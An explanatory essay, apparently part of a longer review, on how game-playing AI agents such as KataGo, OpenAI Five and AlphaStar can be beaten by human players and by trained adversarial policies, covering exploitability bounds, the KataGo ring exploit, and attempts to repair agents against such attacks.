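GamesBeat does not describe the winning tactics, and the results alone don't show whether the ten-win team had found a weakness or was just much better than the others. If it had found one, other teams had at most four days to copy it. Human teams lost the first 458 games. If their chance of winning had been the same throughout, a losing streak that long at the start would have happened about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence that they improved with practice, though stronger teams may have joined later.

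### What an average can hide

A win rate of 99.4% could mean that OpenAI Five had a 99.4% chance against everyone. It could also combine two very different groups of opponents. Suppose a program wins 99.9% of its ordinary games but only half of those against people who know a particular weakness. If these people play 1% of the games, its overall win rate is

0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.994

Over 7,257 games, this program would lose about 43, nearly the same number as OpenAI Five lost. About 36 of those losses would come from the 73 games against people who knew the weakness, and only seven from the other games.

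The difference matters once knowledge spreads. If s is the share of games against informed opponents, the program's win rate is

0.999 × (1 − s) + 0.5 × s

When the share of players who know the weakness reaches s = 10%, the program's win rate falls to 94.9%, and when everyone knows it, the win rate is 50%. The program itself hasn't changed. This drop could not be predicted from the original 99.4% win rate alone, because a program equally likely to beat every player could have had the same win rate and would have stayed at 99.4%.

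Results for each team help to tell these cases apart. According to GamesBeat, teams that beat OpenAI Five at least once won 24% of their games. This figure alone doesn't show that there was a group of informed opponents, because it leaves out teams that never won and so overstates the chance of winning, even if every win was luck. For example, a team that plays four games and wins one by luck has a win rate of 25%.

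A fairer test would leave out each team's first win and count only the games it played afterwards. A lucky team's results would then fall back towards the average of one win in 173, while a team with a reliable strategy would keep winning. The ten-win team evidently kept winning, but the totals aren't enough to judge the other winners.

### The long Generals.io series

The best evidence that people do not always find a way to beat a frozen agent comes from Generals.io. Mithraaaa, the strongest human player, knew the opponent was a bot and still lost 189 of 256 games to it.

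Mithraaaa's total of 67 wins in 256 games doesn't show whether the player was getting better. A player could reach that total by winning about 26% of games throughout, or by winning only 20 of the first 200, then finding a weakness and winning 47 of the last 56. In the second case, the agent would still have won 74% of the series, but it would be losing about five games in six by the end.

Comparing Mithraaaa's win rate in the first 128 games with that in the last 128 could distinguish between these possibilities. If Mithraaaa's chance of winning never changed, the two rates would differ by more than about 11 percentage points only one time in twenty. A larger rise would suggest that Mithraaaa had learned something about the agent, though it could also come from general improvement at the game. A flat win rate would be stronger evidence of robustness than the total alone, at least against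 the strategies Mithraaaa tried.

It would also help to know what Mithraaaa was trying to do. A player who wants to win the next ladder game has little reason to test a strange idea that will probably fail, but one who is looking for weaknesses might accept dozens of defeats to find one. OpenAI's Arena drew many players who were looking for weaknesses, but it lasted only four days. The Generals.io series was much longer but depended on one person's curiosity.

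In Go, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, studied KataGo for months before beating it 2–1 in July 2026, but he started each game with two extra stones. The Korea Times quotes him as saying that even with them he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently, so his win is weaker evidence of an exploitable flaw than a win in a long series on equal terms would be.

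## Adversaries trained to beat a fixed agent

Mithraaaa played the Generals.io agent 256 times, and all the teams in OpenAI's Arena together played 7,257 games, but a program can play millions. Anyone who can run a frozen copy of an agent can train a program against it until the program finds a winning strategy, even one that no person would think of trying. The trained program is called an adversarial policy, or adversary, and the frozen agent is called its victim.

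Training adversaries can add a lot to human scrutiny, as it did in Go. In 2022, trained adversaries found weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited these weaknesses.

### Making the victim part of the environment

Self-play can cycle because the opponent changes along with the learner, but a strategy that beats a frozen victim will keep beating it. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used this fact to turn the attack into a single-player problem.

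Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game moves from situation s to situation s′ when the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action b. The victim chooses b with probability π_v(b | s), which stays fixed. The adversary therefore faces a one-player game with the transition rule

T_adv(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of π_v(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

The victim is now part of the environment, like the terrain. If it has a memory, as OpenAI Five does, s has to include the memory's contents. The adversary doesn't need to know π_v, because it can learn from experience what tends to follow each of its actions. Standard single-agent methods such as PPO are therefore enough. AlphaStar's exploiters worked similarly, except that the main agents they attacked kept learning.

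### What a win rate proves

Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, there are no draws, and the adversary wins a share w of its games. Its average score is

w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−1) = 2w − 1

In a game that treats both players alike, the best response scores at least this much, so

exploitability of the victim ≥ 2w − 1

A 97% win rate therefore means that exploitability is at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. The win rate is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of games. If an adversary wins 973 of 1,000 games, the 95% lower bound on its true win rate is about 96.3%, which gives a lower bound of about 0.93 on exploitability.

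A failed search for a winning adversary does not prove that the victim is safe. If an adversary wins only 30% of its games, the formula gives a lower bound of −0.4 on the victim's exploitability, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative.

The bound also doesn't show whether an adversary won through a trick or by playing better. Rerun, the agent that OpenAI trained from scratch to measure how much compute surgery had saved, won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. If we count each team as one player, OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.96, but the result doesn't show that Rerun relied on a particular blind spot. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a strategy cycle, like the one that links KataGo, its adversary and human amateurs. They also track the compute used to train the adversary, to rule out the trivial attack of training a copy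 of the victim for longer.

### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents from four contests between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker to a finish line. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and another keeps goal. The other two are sumo contests, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". Both robots act at the same time, as in a real-time strategy game, but each can always observe the other.

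Earlier research had trained the victims through self-play against random past versions for between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps. They were the best agents available for these contests, but there is no human standard to compare them with. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores, and was rewarded only for the result.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary played the blocker and won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a blocker that had learned to play normally. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The runner and the blocker have different tasks, so the average payoff under perfect play may not be zero, and the formula above doesn't apply directly. The result still shows that the runner and the normal blocker were not at equilibrium, because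 the blocker could win far more often by changing only its own policy.

The adversaries in Kick and Defend also won while on the ground. In humanoid sumo, a robot that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less often than normal opponents did.

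These victims also played opponents that moved at random or not at all, to test whether any unusual behavior would beat them. Such opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, but between 30% and 50% in Kick and Defend. So in most of the contests, the adversary had to find a particular kind of unusual behavior to beat the victim.

In a further test, the researchers hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the blocker's observed position with a fixed, typical starting position. The normal blocker's win rate then rose from 47% to 78%, but the runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw rather than by physically blocking it. Activity inside the victims' networks fits this explanation. Under a statistical model of network activity in games against normal opponents, the activity in games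 against adversaries was even less likely than the activity in games against random opponents.

Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim becomes more vulnerable as its opponent controls more of its input. An opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers in the victim's input if the robots are humanoids and 15 if they are ants, and adversaries did much worse in ant sumo than in humanoid sumo. This fits the idea, but a four-legged robot is probably also harder to unbalance, which could also explain the result. A cleaner test would use the same robot throughout and vary how many of the opponent's joints the victim can see.

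The researchers then tried to repair the runner by training it further against the adversary. The adversary's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against the normal blocker. Training against a mixture of the two preserved more of its skill, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from just under half before the retraining. When the researchers repeated the attack on each repaired runner, the new adversaries won at least as often as the original had. These adversaries used a different method, lying flat on the ground to trip the runner.

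### KataGo's blind spot

None of these robots was superhuman, so a stronger agent might have been safe. KataGo is a much harder test. It searches ahead before each move, and each step of that search is called a "visit". Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits per move, and more than 600 Elo points above the best human at 512 visits.

The adversary started from random parameters and could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. At first it would have lost every game to the full program, so it trained against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. It then trained against KataGo with gradually more search, up to 131,072 visits a move.

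The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the adversary was then ahead on points under the computer rules being used. A human player might also have passed, because the adversary's scattered stones would count as dead under human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained with the computer rules and that they had set it to use them. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

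Those 1,000 defeats were no sign that KataGo was now safe. The researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness that was also present in the original. The table shows its results against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Estimated lower bound on exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 |
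| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% | 0.44 |

The adversary does worse as KataGo searches more, partly because search helps KataGo avoid mistakes. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing mistake with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight with 500,000. But the adversary also predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo didn't search at all, so its predictions became less accurate as search increased. The lower figures in the last column may therefore partly reflect a weaker attack. More search is also not a practical defense. Ten million visits take more than an hour a move on a powerful home computer, and in five positions from other lost games KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

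In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. In a typical game, the adversary first gives up a small group in one part of the board. KataGo surrounds the group, and its stones form a ring. Over the next hundred or so moves, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. A Go expert on the team thought a player with only a few months' experience might have seen how to save the ring.

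David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that its network has trouble judging groups that loop back on themselves. Such groups are normally very rare, so KataGo would have had little practice with them in self-play. After the attack became public, Wu's team added these positions to KataGo's training. However, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newer adversary still won 56% of games against an updated version with 65,536 visits.

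Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary played more than 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server and ranked at about novice level.

People can copy the adversary's method. The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, learned it from game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then on the same server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same idea against several other leading Go programs. A machine search can thus find a strategy that people can use but had not discovered in years of play.

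### From Go to real-time games

KataGo misjudged situations that self-play rarely produces. The same problem can also occur in StarCraft II and Dota 2, which have far more possible situations than any training run can cover. OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and the Generals.io agent choose their actions without searching ahead, which leaves them less protected than KataGo with search. KataGo was easiest to attack without search, and training the adversary that made this version pass took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

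Other parts of the attack would be harder to adapt to StarCraft II. The Go adversary looked ahead before each move, which is relatively easy when both players see the whole board and take turns. A StarCraft II adversary would have to search despite hidden information and simultaneous moves, or do without search, as the robot adversaries did. The ring around the small group also took more than a hundred moves to prepare, and an adversary that cannot see what its victim is building would find it harder to steer a game so precisely. But the fog of war could also help the adversary, because the victim has to guess what the adversary is hiding.

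Exploits may also be harder for people to copy in a real-time game. Pelrine could place each stone exactly where he wanted it, but a StarCraft player would have to carry out the plan under time pressure, while under attack from an opponent with very precise control.

AlphaStar also trained differently from KataGo, using a league of agents instead of self-play alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with a population of agents may produce more robust agents than self-play, and that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They tested neither idea. However, AlphaStar's main exploiters trained for at most 4 billion steps before a reset, about 2% of a main agent's training. The Go adversary had used 4.7% as much computation as KataGo's training by the time it won 65% of games against the patched program with 4,096 visits. The comparison is rough, partly because games against a program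 that searches take a lot of computation, but it suggests that finding a serious weakness can take more training than AlphaStar's exploiters had.

### An exploiter for every fighting-game agent

The most direct test of league training in a real-time game is the *Street Fighter II* study, in which a new exploiter beat the best league agent. Li and colleagues trained new exploiters against the highest-rated agent from each of their five multi-agent methods and against the agent the populations started from, which had trained only against the game's built-in opponent. The methods trained separate agents for the left and right sides of the screen.

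| Training method | Elo, left / right | Exploiter's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PPO on both sides | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| PPO on both sides, learning at different speeds | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| PPO against the built-in opponent only | – | 99% / 99% |
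| Built-in opponent, for comparison | 1,395 / 1,541 | – |

The exploiter beat every agent at least 88% of the time, which means each has an exploitability of at least 0.76. The left-side league agent was rated 600 points above the agent trained with plain PPO on both sides, yet the exploiter beat them almost equally often. League training made the league agent much better against the other programs in the test but barely protected it from an opponent trained to beat it. The win rates varied by up to five percentage points between runs, so small differences don't reliably rank the methods.

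People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and throwing in low kicks at the right moments, even though the agents had learned some sensible defence, such as blocking when a person attacked.

The victims were not strong, however. Only the left-side league agent was rated above the built-in opponent on its side, and Li and colleagues don't consider any of them superhuman. Their league trained for only about 700 million steps, less than 1% of a single AlphaStar main agent's training. Longer training would probably have removed many of the weaknesses.

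### Positions that a football agent misplays

An alternative to training an opponent is to look for situations that the agent handles badly. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to TiZero, an agent for simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days, mostly through self-play, and was far better than earlier learned agents, but it has not been compared with human players.

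Their method, MADRID, searches for starting positions. It divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is, and stores one position per cell for each of 51 reference policies: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three built-in bots. It repeatedly takes a stored position, moves the players and the ball slightly at random, and calculates

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

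where V(A, B) is the average result for team A when it starts from that position against team B. A goal for A counts as 1, a goal for B as −1 and no goal as 0. If the new position has a higher regret than the one stored in its cell, it takes that place. A positive regret means that the reference policy did better than TiZero did from the same position against the same opponent.

From random positions, TiZero did better than all the reference policies. In the positions MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero about 90% of the time, and the reference policies scored against it in about 70% of cases. TiZero passed to team-mates who were clearly offside, shot from poor angles and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal.

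These failures are real mistakes, but they don't give a lower bound on TiZero's exploitability. MADRID can place the players anywhere, while an opponent in a full match would have to reach the same position through play. Each estimate also comes from only four short games. Since the search keeps the highest score it finds, it will favor some positions where the reference policy was just lucky.

One of the weaknesses looks exploitable in an ordinary match. TiZero's players always sprint, and they try to block opponents instead of tackling them. In one example, an attacker running slowly with the ball got past three defenders and scored. An opponent can slow down at any point in a game, so a trained adversary could probably learn to use this, though Samvelyan and colleagues didn't train one.

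### StarCraft II, in miniature and in full

Researchers have also attacked agents in small StarCraft II battles, in which each side has a few units and no base to build. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the attacker takes over one unit on a team. The unit leaves its team-mates, hides until they have almost lost, and then walks towards the enemy to die. Occasionally it lures some of its team-mates away too. The attacker can produce similar behavior by distorting only what the unit observes.

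An opponent in a normal match can't take over a unit or alter what that unit observes, so this attack tests a different kind of robustness. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to a normal match because its attackers act within the game, but they belong to neither side. Both attacks targeted small research agents, far below the level of an agent that beats professionals at the full game.

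A limited search of the literature found no adversary trained against AlphaStar, OpenAI Five, DI-star (an open-source StarCraft II agent) or any comparable agent that plays a full game. The search may have missed one, or a developer may have run such a test without publishing it. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' smaller copy of AlphaStar, which won 1% of its games against its toughest opponent. That would put its exploitability at about 0.98. The opponent was probably not trained to beat this particular agent, so it may have won by playing better overall, by exploiting a blind spot in the agent, or both.

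### What an attacker needs

An attacker mainly needs to play many games against the victim. The adversary that made KataGo pass trained on about 92,000 games, and the one that captured its ring-shaped groups of stones trained on about a million. A million games of Dota 2 at 45 minutes each would take 86 years if played one after another, so an attacker has to run many copies of the victim at once, preferably faster than real time. Outsiders can't do this with OpenAI Five or AlphaStar because OpenAI and DeepMind have not released them.

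The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's parameters. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries could only play against the victim and observe its actions. Wang and colleagues' adversary could also query KataGo's network for the move it would make in any position, which let the adversary plan ahead.

The attacker also doesn't need to see everything in the game. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) attacked teams of simulated predators by training the prey they were chasing. They hid part of the scene from the prey and trained a separate policy for each number of predators in view. Depending on what they hid, this reduced the predators' performance to between 52% and 59% of its level against simple scripted prey. The attack worked even when the prey couldn't see the predators at all, because the prey are faster and learned to flee to the edge of the map. Since this is simply good play,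 the experiment is weak evidence of hidden flaws in the predators, though it does show that an adversary can learn with a restricted view.

Someone who can't run the victim might train an adversary against a similar agent and hope that the same strategy works on the victim. In Go, without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine did much better against programs he had not trained on, because he understood the strategy and could adapt it. An attacker might practise against DI-star and try the resulting strategy on AlphaStar, but would probably need a person to work out why it wins.

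The Generals.io agent is much easier to test, because Straka has published it along with its fast simulator. An attack that used the same share of the victim's training computation as the KataGo attack would take about 94 GPU-hours, or about one day on four GPUs.

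## Repairing weaknesses and meeting unfamiliar opponents

Once developers know how an agent loses, they can train it to stop losing that way. Testing whether it can also handle strategies it has never met requires opponents that played no part in training. AlphaStar's developers built a set of such opponents. In Go, researchers have gone further and trained new adversaries against each repaired program.

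### AlphaStar's held-out strategies

Vinyals and colleagues hand-picked 17 strategies, including the Cannon Rush and early flying units, and trained a validation agent for each. Each validation agent specialised in its strategy because it received the same summary z of a human strategy in every game, whereas a main agent in the league received a different z from game to game. The validation agents trained without exploiters, and agents in the league never trained against them.

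The researchers then played the main agents against each validation agent 160 times and counted a side as winning the matchup if it took more than 80 games. Over the 44 days of training, the main agents won a growing share of these matchups. The caption of the published graph reverses the two sides, but according to the main text, the main agents improved.

This count doesn't show how badly the main agents did in the matchups they lost, because an 81–79 result counts as much as a 160–0 result. Two equally strong agents could also easily finish 90–70 by chance.

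The validation agents came from the same human data as the league. Both they and the main agents followed summaries of human games, so the main agents had probably met many of the same strategies in training. Testing against the validation agents shows that AlphaStar got better at handling new versions of human strategies, but not how it would handle a strategy that no human uses. Even for known strategies the improvement had limits, since Grandmasters beat AlphaStar on the ladder with the Cannon Rush, one of the strategies in the validation set.

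### Three repairs in Go

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a team that included several of KataGo's original attackers tested three ways to repair the program. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun the first in December 2022, when he had KataGo start 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack, in which an adversary surrounds a ring of KataGo's stones. Go players online found other versions of the attack, and the share of games started from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent. The repaired program never lost to the original adversary.

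The team then trained new adversaries against the December 2023 version. One won 65% of games by capturing a slightly different kind of ring. Another, trained from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings, found a new weakness. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the capture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 visits per move, but it did worse against deeper search.

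Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Another adversary won 75% of games against the version from May, using a longer and larger ring.

For their second repair, the researchers alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the repaired KataGo until it won most games or ran out of computing budget. KataGo usually learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games and kept its defences against the earlier ones. But the last adversary still won 59% of games against the final version of KataGo.

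For the third repair, the researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The choice followed a suggestion by Wu that KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighborhoods, learns a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. The researchers estimate that the new program plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 search visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, after further training, beat it in 78% of games, again with rings.

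The table shows the best ring attack on each program. The last column includes all the training the adversary had inherited from earlier versions.

| Repair | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training computation, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
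| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 10% in the first row is a newer estimate than Wang and colleagues' 14%. The 467% is high because the transformer program trained only briefly, while its adversary's total includes all the computation used for the original attack. Adapting that attack to the transformer took about 73% as much computation as training the transformer program.

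### Why the repairs did not carry over

The successful rings differ in size, position and the stones inside them. People barely notice these differences because the same defence always works: capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, an amateur can find the right defence practically every time. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise the particular rings in its training games without learning what they have in common. The repaired robot runners in Gleave and colleagues' experiments had a similar weakness, and new adversaries beat them by a different method.

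Given the transformer result, the convolutional network is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers suspect self-play, in which a program only meets opponents that share its blind spots. The Generals.io agent also combines a transformer with self-play, so there is no particular reason to think its design protects it from such attacks.

The nine-round repair resembles AlphaStar's league. In Go, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, whereas AlphaStar's exploiters used only three times as many chips as its main agents. A league may therefore easily devote too little computation to finding attacks, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because the Go programs search before each move. The Go researchers propose ways of finding attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them. They also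 suggest methods such as PSRO, which might discover the ring attack during training.

Search gave the repaired programs some protection that real-time agents lack. One new adversary, trained without any of the intermediate versions, won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. With very little search, the repaired programs often lost even to the adversaries they had trained against. If real-time agents have weaknesses like KataGo's, such repairs may therefore help them less than they helped KataGo.

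### Varying the training games

Developers can also try to prevent weaknesses by varying the training games. Berner and colleagues randomised OpenAI Five's games partly to prepare it for the many strategies people use. They compare this with training a robot in varied simulations so that it can cope with the real world.

OpenAI Five trained in games where both teams were drawn at random from the hero pool. Heroes started with small random changes to their gold, level, armor, speed and other attributes. In real matches, its scripts always bought the same items for a given hero, but in training they added, removed or swapped some of them, so the agent met opponents with items it would never buy itself.

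Randomising the items probably weakened some of the opponents the agent practised against, because the standard item lists were carefully designed. The final agent did well against people who bought many different items, which fits the idea that the variation helped, but the researchers didn't train a comparable agent without it. They made that comparison only for the random assignment of heroes to areas of the map.

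More variety can also slow learning. Berner and colleagues' short experiment with 80 heroes suggested only a small delay. But when OpenAI trained the full system with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, its play with the new heroes only reached about the level of the top 5% of human players. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG. OpenAI didn't know whether the cause was the size of the network, the choice of opponents or too little time.

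### Unfamiliar maps

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents trained on a new, randomly generated map in every game, so they learned to play on a whole family of maps instead of memorising one. In a tournament with 40 people, they won more often than the humans on maps that neither side had seen.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, an early version of their paper on these agents, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) also describe a test in which two professional game testers repeatedly played a fixed pair of agents on the same complicated map, which the agents had never trained on. The testers studied the agents' preferred routes, drew them on paper, and talked to each other during games to carry flags around those routes. After six hours of practice they won consistently, whereas they won only 25% of games when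 the map changed every game.

This is clear evidence that people can learn to beat frozen real-time agents reliably. Changing the map took away the testers' advantage but didn't repair the agents, which were the same in both tests. The change probably kept people from using what they had just learned, as did giving MaNa and TLO a different AlphaStar agent to play in each game. The fixed map may also have been unusually hard for the agents, so comparing the two tests doesn't show how much of the testers' success came from repetition alone.

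AlphaStar was never tested on an unfamiliar map. Blizzard changed the ladder's maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's games on Battle.net, and AlphaStar had trained on only four of the seven maps in the new pool. DeepMind had it play on those four instead of retraining it. The ladder's rules allowed this, because human players may also exclude maps as long as they keep at least four. AlphaStar's Grandmaster ratings therefore do not measure how well it would play on a new map, though human players have to learn new maps whenever the pool changes.

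A weakness may appear only when the agent faces a certain opponent on a certain map. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that accounts for this by choosing the environment and opponent for each training game as a pair. An agent that usually defends well but struggles against early attacks on small maps would then practice that combination more.

### When the game changes

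Companies that run online games regularly change the rules. A patch might reduce the resources a unit requires or strengthen a weapon, making a strategy work that used to fail. An agent's test results therefore apply only to the version of the game it was tested on, and a patch can expose it to strategies that training never rewarded.

OpenAI Five trained through three major updates of Dota 2. Berner and colleagues found that the agent usually played well enough in a new version to adapt smoothly as training continued. However, one update changed the hero Lich so heavily that OpenAI removed him from the pool, leaving 17 heroes instead of 18.

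Berner and colleagues didn't measure how much skill a frozen agent loses when the game changes, so there is only indirect evidence. To plot the agent's rating over the whole project, they tested old versions of it in the final version of Dota 2, and they warn that this puts the old versions at a disadvantage. A person can read a list of changes and adjust a plan before the first game. OpenAI Five needed more training games to adjust, although surgery meant it didn't have to start from scratch.

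### Unfamiliar teammates

The Capture the Flag agents also had to work with partners they had never met. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents at once and drew both teammates and opponents from this group, so no agent could rely on a partner that played exactly as it did. In the tournament, teams of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as their partner, and these mixed teams won about 5% of the time. Survey participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, according to Google DeepMind (2019).

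OpenAI Five had less preparation, because copies of the same network had controlled all five heroes in every training game. In April 2019, OpenAI let people play alongside it without extra training. Its developers had expected to need some and were surprised by how well it worked. Testers said they felt supported, and one described a teammate that sacrificed itself to save her. These are impressions, and OpenAI published no win rates for mixed teams. A friendly match also doesn't show whether the agent would adapt to a teammate whose plans conflict with its own.

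Finding such conflicts is harder than finding a winning opponent. When two players share the same reward, an adversary trained to lower its partner's score can do so by refusing to cooperate. In *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together, some agents trained this way stood in front of the plates so their partner could never finish a dish. An agent learns nothing from practising with such a partner, because nobody could succeed with it.

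In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) solve this problem by requiring the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner. Suppose two players each choose left or right and score 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't, but the adversary can also wreck the game, in which case both lose a point. If its partner always chooses left, an ordinary adversary wrecks the game. A rational adversary can't, because wrecking is never the best response to any partner, but it can choose right, which is the best response to a partner who also chooses right. Its partner therefore learns to choose each side half the time, which guarantees an average of 0.5 points with any rational partner.

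To enforce the rule, the method gives the adversary a separate training partner called a manipulator. The adversary, with parameters θ, learns only to score well with the manipulator, whose parameters are θ_M:

θ′ = θ + ∇_θ U(θ, θ_M)

Here U is the adversary's own score, and the size of the step is left out. The manipulator looks ahead to the updated adversary and changes its own parameters in the direction

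∇_(θ_M) [ −U_victim(θ′) ]

where U_victim is what the victim scores when it plays with the updated adversary. The manipulator thus encourages habits that work well with itself but badly with the victim. Once training is over, the researchers discard it.

In *Overcooked*, this method found a partner that reduced a self-play agent's score to 4.6 points, from 240 when it played with a copy of itself. The agent expected both cooks to move around each other clockwise, but the adversary moved counterclockwise. In a coin-collecting game, a self-play agent's average reward fell from 0.98 to 0.16 under the strongest of the new attacks. An agent trained with one version of the method scored 0.93 in training and 0.84 against the same kind of attack. A different attack barely affected the self-play agent.

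All these games are far smaller than Dota 2. Lauffer and colleagues found that one version of their method took about six times as long to run as self-play, and they have no proof that it always produces rational strategies. The rule makes no difference in a two-player zero-sum game, because an adversary that beats its victim is already acting in its own interest. The method is therefore of little use for AlphaStar, but it could help prepare an agent like OpenAI Five for human teammates.

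### Playing safely or punishing mistakes

An agent that is hard to exploit may win less from weak opponents. Take the rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An agent can play paper with probability ε and otherwise choose at random. Against this player it gains

0.25 × ε

points a game, but its exploitability is

1 × ε

because an opponent who always plays scissors beats every extra paper. With ε = 0.2, the agent gains 0.05 points a game and risks losing 0.2. It is a good bet only if the agent is fairly sure whom it is facing.

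AlphaStar's training emphasized worst-case performance. Vinyals and colleagues describe prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) as an approximate way to raise an agent's lowest win rate, whereas drawing opponents with equal probability raises its average. Even so, agents trained with PFSP alone were rated higher than those trained against all past versions equally, and they were less exploitable by the researchers' measures. Both kinds of agent were far from perfect, so better training could raise their ratings and make them less exploitable at the same time.

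After nine rounds of repair, KataGo lost 66% of its games to the unrepaired version when both used 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo. The researchers had expected some drop in strength from giving so many training games to the adversary. Perfect play in Go would be both as strong as possible and impossible to exploit, so the drop comes from limited training and a limited network rather than from the rules of the game.

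Rock-paper-scissors also makes safe play look worse than it is, because none of its moves is bad in itself. In StarCraft II, someone who forgets to build an army loses to any competent opponent, even a very cautious one. A safe agent can therefore beat weak players nearly every time, though it gives up some extra wins against opponents whose play is sound but predictable.

An agent could avoid much of this choice by playing safely at first and adapting once it has seen how its opponent plays, although the opponent might fake a weakness to trap it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests a related defence, in which the program keeps learning while its attackers learn. AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the Generals.io agent did not have this defence when they played people.
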